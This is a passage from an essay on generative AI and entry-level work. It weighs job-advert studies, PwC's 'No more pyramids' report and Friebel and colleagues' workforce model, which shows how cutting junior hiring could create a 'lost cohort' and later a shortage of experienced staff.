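A shift toward problem framing should appear first in software, because AI has taken over more of the technical work there than almost anywhere else. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) examined nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell 14 to 15 percent relative to those for senior ones, but there was no such fall in mechanical engineering.

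Employers also began asking for more experience in jobs with the same titles as before. The remaining junior advertisements put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on AI-specific skills. This somewhat supports premise 2, that cheap technical work raises the value of selecting and framing problems. But "problem solving" in an advertisement could mean anything from working out what a customer needs to finding a bug, and attention to detail sounds more like verification than framing. Since employers also want more experience, they don't seem to be looking for people with broad but shallow knowledge.

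Junior jobs have not obviously become broader. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match job advertisements to a standard list of tasks. At companies that adopted AI, the tasks AI can do became less common in junior advertisements after 2023, but tasks previously done by senior staff did not measurably move into junior jobs to replace them. This counts against the hope that beginners, freed from routine work, will make interesting decisions sooner.

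The case that the job has broadened is stronger for experienced engineers. PwC's *No more pyramids* describes one experienced engineer directing teams of AI agents that design, test, review and document software, work that companies used to divide among several groups. This fits the Claude Code data, in which users made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. It also fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that human work now delays software between writing and release.

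It is harder to say how far this has gone at the leading laboratories. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the engineers could be choosing what to build or spending the day reviewing. They probably cover more stages of software development than they used to, which makes them broader, but only within a field they already know well.

PwC's own hiring is a useful check on its forecast that generalists are on the rise, because consultants who move between industries are about as close to professional generalists as a large company employs. In January 2026, the month *No more pyramids* came out, the firm announced a specialized career track for engineers and data scientists that runs from intern to partner (Bloomberg Tax, *PwC Elevates Engineer Roles as AI Dominates Big Four Agenda*, 2026). Its American chief executive later said that it had hired fewer consultants and accountants than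 two years earlier and was taking on more engineers and machine-learning experts (The Next Web, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*).

### Where the next generation will learn

PwC says its new generalists can oversee all of software development because they have "already built software without AI agents' help." An unsigned essay from TinyFish points out that this makes the new generalist "a former specialist". Today's engineers can judge an agent's work because they used to do that work by hand. People who start now may never do so, and will eventually have to supervise agents doing work they never learned to do themselves.

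If the essay is right, premise 5, that generalists need little depth of their own, may seem true only because today's generalists already have some. IG's Olga Pirog similarly said that nobody develops taste without doing the work, and the art students in Chicago discovered what their drawings were about partly by drawing. Companies that save money by hiring fewer juniors could therefore be relying on experienced workers' judgment without developing it in their successors. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told IMD, a Swiss business school, that under the old arrangement there was an implicit contract in which young people did routine work and moved up as they learned.

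Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model what happens when companies break that contract. Juniors and seniors do the same kind of task, but seniors do more of it. Each year some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people of both kinds leave. In the long run, the number of juniors for each senior is:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who learn enough × share of juniors who stay)

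Suppose 10 percent of seniors leave each year, 10 percent of juniors learn enough to move up, and 80 percent of juniors stay. The formula gives 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 1.25 juniors per senior, so an economy with 100 seniors needs 125 juniors to keep replacing the seniors who leave. If each junior does one task and each senior does two, the whole workforce does 325 tasks.

Now suppose AI makes everybody 50 percent more productive, while the number of tasks stays the same. The 100 seniors can do 300 tasks, which leaves only 25 for juniors. About 17 juniors can do those, so 108 of the 125 junior jobs disappear at once. But then too few juniors are being trained to replace the seniors who leave, so companies gradually have to hire more juniors. The economy ends up with about 67 seniors and 83 juniors, the same ratio as before.

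Hiring recovers smoothly in this example, but after some larger shocks in the model it swings between freezes and surges. Either way, people who start their careers during the freeze become what Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort", with little chance to work or learn, while those who come later benefit from a shortage of seniors. A company also loses value if its work depends on knowledge that outsiders don't have, because it can't make up the shortage by hiring from outside.

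In the model, hiring fewer juniors need not lead to a shortage of seniors if AI also helps juniors learn faster. If 20 percent of juniors learned enough to become seniors each year instead of 10 percent, the economy would need only 0.625 juniors for each senior and could keep that ratio permanently without running short. A drop in junior hiring could therefore lead to such a shortage if AI hinders learning, but not if AI speeds it up enough.

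Friebel and colleagues cite evidence that AI tools can help new workers catch up with experienced ones faster when the employer provides support. They also cite evidence that students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it but significantly worse on exams once they lost it. Both findings concern tasks that someone else had set. A beginner might learn to answer customers' questions faster with AI without learning to notice when customers are asking about the wrong product.

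PwC recommends that firms keep hiring beginners, give them AI agents and train them as apprentices. It favors an "hourglass" structure with many juniors, few middle managers and a strong senior tier, and says it is building one itself. But The Next Web reports that an internal PwC presentation showed three successive years of cuts to its targets for hiring American graduates, though the firm may still intend to expand its junior ranks.

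The consultancy McKinsey proposes recording how a company's best people think, including their decision rules and past judgments, so that juniors' AI tools can draw on it. This would probably help juniors produce better work. But experts can only write down codified knowledge, which AI already handles well, and juniors may most need the tacit knowledge that experts can't write down. I expect the approach to work better for drafting a standard contract than for deciding whether the client should make the deal.

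It is too early to see a shortage of experienced people, because anyone shut out of a first job in 2023 would still be fairly junior today. If a shortage comes, people trained before AI will be scarcer and could earn more for framing problems, at least until AI gets better at framing or companies start training people again. A rise in their pay would be poor evidence that workers should acquire breadth, because it might only reflect that they learned their trade when employers still paid for training.
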